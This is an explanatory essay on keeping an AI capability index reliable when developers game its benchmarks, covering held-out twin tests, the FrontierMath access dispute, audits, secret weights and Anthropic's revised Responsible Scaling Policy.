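An index that predicts well when it is published can get worse once developers start competing on one of its components or a government writes one into law. The builder needs a way to notice this and should decide in advance how to respond, because someone who waits will be tempted to keep the components that make good headlines and drop the embarrassing ones.

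### A maintenance procedure

1. Record the date on which each component became a target or entered a rule.
2. For each component, keep a comparable series that nobody gains from raising.
3. Test whether the relationship between the two series changed at the recorded date.
4. Decide before running the test what size of change will lower the component's weight, and what will remove it.

A component can have several possible dates, because companies may respond to a law as soon as lawmakers propose it, and a benchmark usually becomes a target gradually as more developers quote it. The builder should choose one date for the main test, such as the first time a leading developer advertises its score on the benchmark. The comparable series has to start before that date so that there is an earlier relationship to compare with.

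For a benchmark, the best comparable series is a held-out twin, a second test with the same kinds of questions at the same difficulty, which developers never see. The builder can then fit

Δh = a + b·Δp + D(c + d·Δp) + e

Here Δp is the change in the public score from one model to the next, Δh is the change in the twin's score, and e is the error. D is 0 before the recorded date and 1 after it. The slope is b before the date and b + d after it, so if d is zero, the relationship hasn't changed.

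In a hypothetical case, a 10-point rise on a public coding test corresponded to an 8-point rise on its twin before developers began to advertise their scores, but only a 3-point rise afterwards. If the public score then rises by 20 points, a forecaster who still uses the old slope of 0.8 will predict a 16-point rise on the twin, while the new slope of 0.3 gives a rise of 6 points.

Suppose the standard errors of the two slopes are 0.11 and 0.14. The standard error of the difference is √(0.11² + 0.14²), or about 0.18, so the fall of 0.5 is 2.8 standard errors. If the builder wrote down the date in advance, a fall of about 2 standard errors is enough at the usual 5% level. The threshold rises to about 3 if the builder searched most of the record for the date with the largest break, because the largest of many differences is often big by chance. This fall therefore counts as a break only if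 the builder wrote down the date in advance.

The rule for what to do next could look like this:

| Result at the recorded date | Action |
|---|---|
| Slope falls by less than 2 standard errors | Keep the weight and test again when more models are out |
| Slope falls by at least 2, and the new slope is at least 2 above zero | Multiply the weight by new slope / old slope |
| Slope falls by at least 2, and the new slope is less than 2 above zero | Remove the component |

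The new slope of 0.3 is just over 2 standard errors above zero, so the public test stays in the index. The builder multiplies its weight by 0.3/0.8, which cuts a weight of 0.20 to 0.075, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The builder could instead replace the public test with the twin, but public scores often come out the day a model is released, while an independent tester may need weeks to run the twin.

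With only a few models after the date, the test can miss even a large fall in predictive power, so passing it is weak evidence that a component is still sound. Testing many components will also turn up some false breaks by chance. The builder should therefore keep calculating the removed components and the old version of the index, to be able to spot and reverse mistakes.

### Gaming, a ceiling or a successful response

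A fall in the slope from 0.8 to 0.3 may indicate gaming, but a ceiling on the twin can also cause it. Faulty questions, like those in SWE-bench Verified, can limit the best scores on the twin while models keep improving on the public test. A ceiling on the public test alone raises the slope, because better models still gain on the twin but have little left to gain on the public test.

If a policy response succeeds, the public test and its twin still agree, but the event they predicted doesn't happen. The builder therefore has to check both whether the public test agrees with the twin and whether the twin still predicts the target.

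| Explanation | Public test and twin | Twin and target | Further data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Public test rises faster | Relationship holds | Scores on newly written questions, and a check of the training data |
| Ceiling on both tests | Both level off | Target may keep rising | A harder test, and a review of the unsolved questions |
| Ceiling on the twin only | Public test rises faster | Target may keep rising | A review of the twin's unsolved questions |
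| Successful policy response | Relationship holds | Predicted event doesn't happen | Dated records of decisions, and similar cases where nobody responded |

New questions are particularly useful for diagnosing gaming. If models do much worse on new questions than on old public questions of equal difficulty, they have probably memorised some of the old ones. If they do equally well on both, the twin may cover different skills.

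A held-out twin can also fail to detect gaming. Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from practice with multiple-choice questions, and a held-out twin in the same format would have shown the same lead. To detect this kind of gaming, the builder must either add a test in a different format or, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, give all the models the same practice before testing them.

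A change in technology can also break the relationship between the twin and the target. If the relationship has broken even in places where nobody acted on the warning, a policy response is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Who holds the held-out test

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very difficult mathematics, shows why it matters who can see a held-out test. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, the problems were unpublished, and many people assumed no AI company could see them. On 20 December OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model. The same day, Epoch's paper on the test acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time, according to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

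In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for all but 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch was still finalising those 50, so it could not yet independently confirm o3's score. Epoch's contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the o3 announcement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu called this a mistake, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

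Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters on the forum post replied that a company can still optimise for the test without training on it, by running many small experimental models on the problems and keeping the methods that score best. Rival companies could not do this, because Epoch had not given them the problems. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o3.

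Later results give no sign that OpenAI's access inflated its scores. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compare scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with scores on problems that Epoch holds out. Tier 4 is FrontierMath's hardest level.

| Model and level | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
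| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4 the models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, perhaps because those problems are easier. On Tiers 1–3 they did 10 points worse on the unseen problems, but with only 53 such problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 15 points. Detecting a 10-point gap would take roughly 200 problems in each set, and more to detect it reliably.

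Comparing score gains from one model to the next is a better test of gaming than comparing one model's scores on the two sets of problems, because it doesn't depend on the sets being equally hard. From GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, the Tier 4 score rose by 7 points on the problems OpenAI has and by 5 on the others. These gains amount to two more problems solved in the first set and one more in the second, which is far too few to establish anything.

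So the dispute isn't evidence that the o3 score was false. But outsiders couldn't have checked it at the time, and "held out" meant something different for each developer. Anyone who uses such a test in an index should find out who owns the questions, who has the solutions, who runs the test and how often each developer has tried it.

### Other defences and their costs

Companies are less likely to inflate a measure if doing so is expensive. A company can easily announce a data centre, but it can raise a measure of electricity use only by buying more electricity. However, measures like this often come too late to give much warning. The $100,000 study fee in Texas is a compromise that probably deters a landowner with no customer but means little to a company planning to spend billions.

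Audits can find both false reports and honest mistakes. Suppose a company gains $10 million from a false figure and has a 10% chance of being caught. If it has to give back the gain when caught, the fine on top of that must exceed $90 million to make lying unprofitable on average. Honest mistakes can be just as serious. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the whole test.

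Rotating test questions limits the damage when some leak. Sarma and colleagues recommend funding tests that add new questions every month or generate them as the model takes the test, run by organisations outside the leading laboratories. According to a commenter on the forum post, job advertisements for FrontierMath offered authors $300 to $1,000 per problem. At those rates, replacing 50 problems a month would cost $15,000 to $50,000 in fees alone. As with METR's two sets of tasks, the builder also has to run some of the same models on both the old and new editions.

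Existing papers can help a model answer even a newly written question. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

### Keeping the weights secret

An index builder can also hide how much each component counts. Jeremy Bentham used the same idea in 1830, when he argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the exam would cover. *U.S. News*, by contrast, published the weights in its rankings of American law schools. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

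In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) work out when secrecy helps. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. The employer wants effort on both. If the employer publishes fixed rates of pay for each task, at least some workers will neglect the harder one, even if they can choose from several pay schemes. The employer can instead pick at random between two schemes that favour different tasks, and reveal the choice only after the work is done.

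Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between coding and reliability. The index's secret weights for the two are equally likely to be 0.7 and 0.3 or the reverse. Putting all ten units into coding will score 7 or 3, while putting five into each will score 5 for certain. A developer who dislikes risk will split the effort. If coding is slightly easier to improve, a developer who cares only about the average score will still put everything into coding.

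Secrecy therefore works only on people who dislike risk, and it exposes them to more of it. Ederer and colleagues prove that publishing the pay formula is better if the worker isn't risk-averse enough or has no private knowledge about the tasks, or if the employer doesn't need much balance between the tasks. Secrecy is better, for example, when workers have only a slight preference for one task. These results are theoretical, and a large AI company with many products may not worry much about a bad score on one index.

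If an index has ten public components and fixed secret weights, readers can work out the weights from about ten monthly readings, though rounding would make it take longer. To keep the weights secret, the builder would have to change them regularly, and then a rise in the index could come from the new weights rather than from the components.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

In the earlier example of a credit score, the lender kept adjusting the score's weight to match the latest data until both the weight and the slope settled at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik show that the lender can do better by committing to a weight below 0.68. Borrowers then have less reason to game the score, which makes it more informative.

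With the same assumptions as before, the reading is η + βγ, where η is true quality, γ is gaming ability and β is the weight. The lender's estimate is β times the reading. Leaving out constants, the error is (β − 1)η + β²γ, and its average square is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

| Weight (β) | Slope in the new data | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (from data before any gaming) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (matches the new data) | 0.68 | 0.32 |
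| 0.59 (lowest error) | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 0 (ignores the score) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Using the original weight is as bad as ignoring the score. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the error by about 9%, but that gain is hard to keep. Once borrowers have responded to the lower weight, the slope in the new data is 0.74, and the lender will be tempted to raise the weight. If borrowers expect that, they will keep gaming the score as before.

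Competition makes the commitment harder to keep. A bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will make worse loans than its rivals, and borrowers will still game the scores because other banks use them. An index builder is in the same position if developers mainly care about a benchmark because of customers and the press. Lowering the benchmark's weight in one index won't change their behaviour, so the builder should use the weight that fits the latest data. Reducing the weight below that makes sense only if the index is important enough to affect what developers do. It also assumes that gaming produces nothing useful, whereas the exam preparation in Brazil did.

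| Defence | Works best against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measures that are expensive to fake | Empty announcements and duplicate requests | Often too late to give much warning |
| Audits | False reports and faulty questions | Experts' time and access to private records |
| Held-out tests | Memorised questions | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Rotating tests | Leaks and repeated attempts | New questions, and linking each edition to the last |
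| Undisclosed weights | Effort concentrated on one component | More risk for developers, and readings that are hard to compare |
| Lower weights | Gaming that responds to the index | Some wasted information, and a promise that is hard to keep |

### Secrecy and public scrutiny

The case for secrecy is strongest for the questions, because developers can't reliably remove published questions from their training data. Publishing the questions lets outsiders find mistakes, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them quickly. OpenAI reported the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a public test, about 18 months after releasing it. Epoch made a large correction to FrontierMath, which is mostly secret, about 19 months after announcing it.

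Secrecy about funding and access has no such benefit. Disclosing that OpenAI owned most of FrontierMath would not have helped any model solve a problem, and it would have let readers judge the o3 score with that in mind. The builder should publish who paid, who has access and how the scoring works, and keep only the current questions private. It can release retired questions with each new edition. The weights should also be public, because people can work them out anyway and a builder could quietly change secret weights to get a preferred result.

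Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report internal figures confidentially to auditors or governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals. This would reveal less to competitors than publishing each company's figures, but a sharp change at one company may not be visible in the total.

### Automatic triggers and continuing judgement

Users of the index also have to decide what to do when it crosses a threshold. Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed many milestones, such as professional exams, and no single one changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts dispute what a crossing means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

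Every false alarm would also trigger an automatic response, and a threshold with serious consequences gives companies a reason to influence the measurement. The threshold may also become less closely related to the danger it is meant to mark. In a survey of 25 AI researchers cited by Bodkin and colleagues, one researcher argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the underlying risk.

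The reason to fix the response in advance is that the people who interpret a warning often have money at stake. A company that has spent a year on a model can nearly always find a reason to dismiss a bad result. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on automated research without saying what level would make them limit that research. They propose independent audits in which researchers must explain their AI-assisted work without help from AI. If the researchers can't, development of that work would stop until they can, and repeated failures would lead to wider restrictions.

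Anthropic made a commitment of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The company would stop training if its AI reached a certain threshold and it could not be sure the AI was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that, in the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

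GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic recast some planned protections as industry-wide recommendations, and added regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals. It also promised to match competitors' protections that are more effective and cost about the same.

People disagree about whether this broke a promise. The person who led work on the new version says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers didn't make similar commitments, but accepts that the company had made it easy to think otherwise. A critic replied in the comments that employees had never described the policy as conditional on what rivals did. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders concluded that such promises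 from AI companies are worthless.

The competitive pressure was foreseeable in 2023, so the policy could have stated exactly which actions by rivals would release Anthropic from its pledge. A conditional promise would have been weaker but more reliable. Anthropic could still pause after dropping the pledge, and it did pause some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. However, it did so by its own judgement, and outsiders had no rule to hold it to.

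An index user can combine the two approaches by making the review automatic and leaving the most consequential decisions to judgement. Sarma and colleagues themselves recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, for example when AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Crossing a threshold could automatically delay a release by two weeks while independent testers repeat the measurement. The company would then have to publish its decision and reasons by a fixed date. The short delay limits the disruption from a false alarm, and the deadline makes a real warning harder to ignore.

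The builder should also record when a rule stops using a component of the index. Once a high score no longer obliges a company to stop training, the company has less reason to keep the score low, and the relationship between scores on the test and scores on its held-out version may change again.
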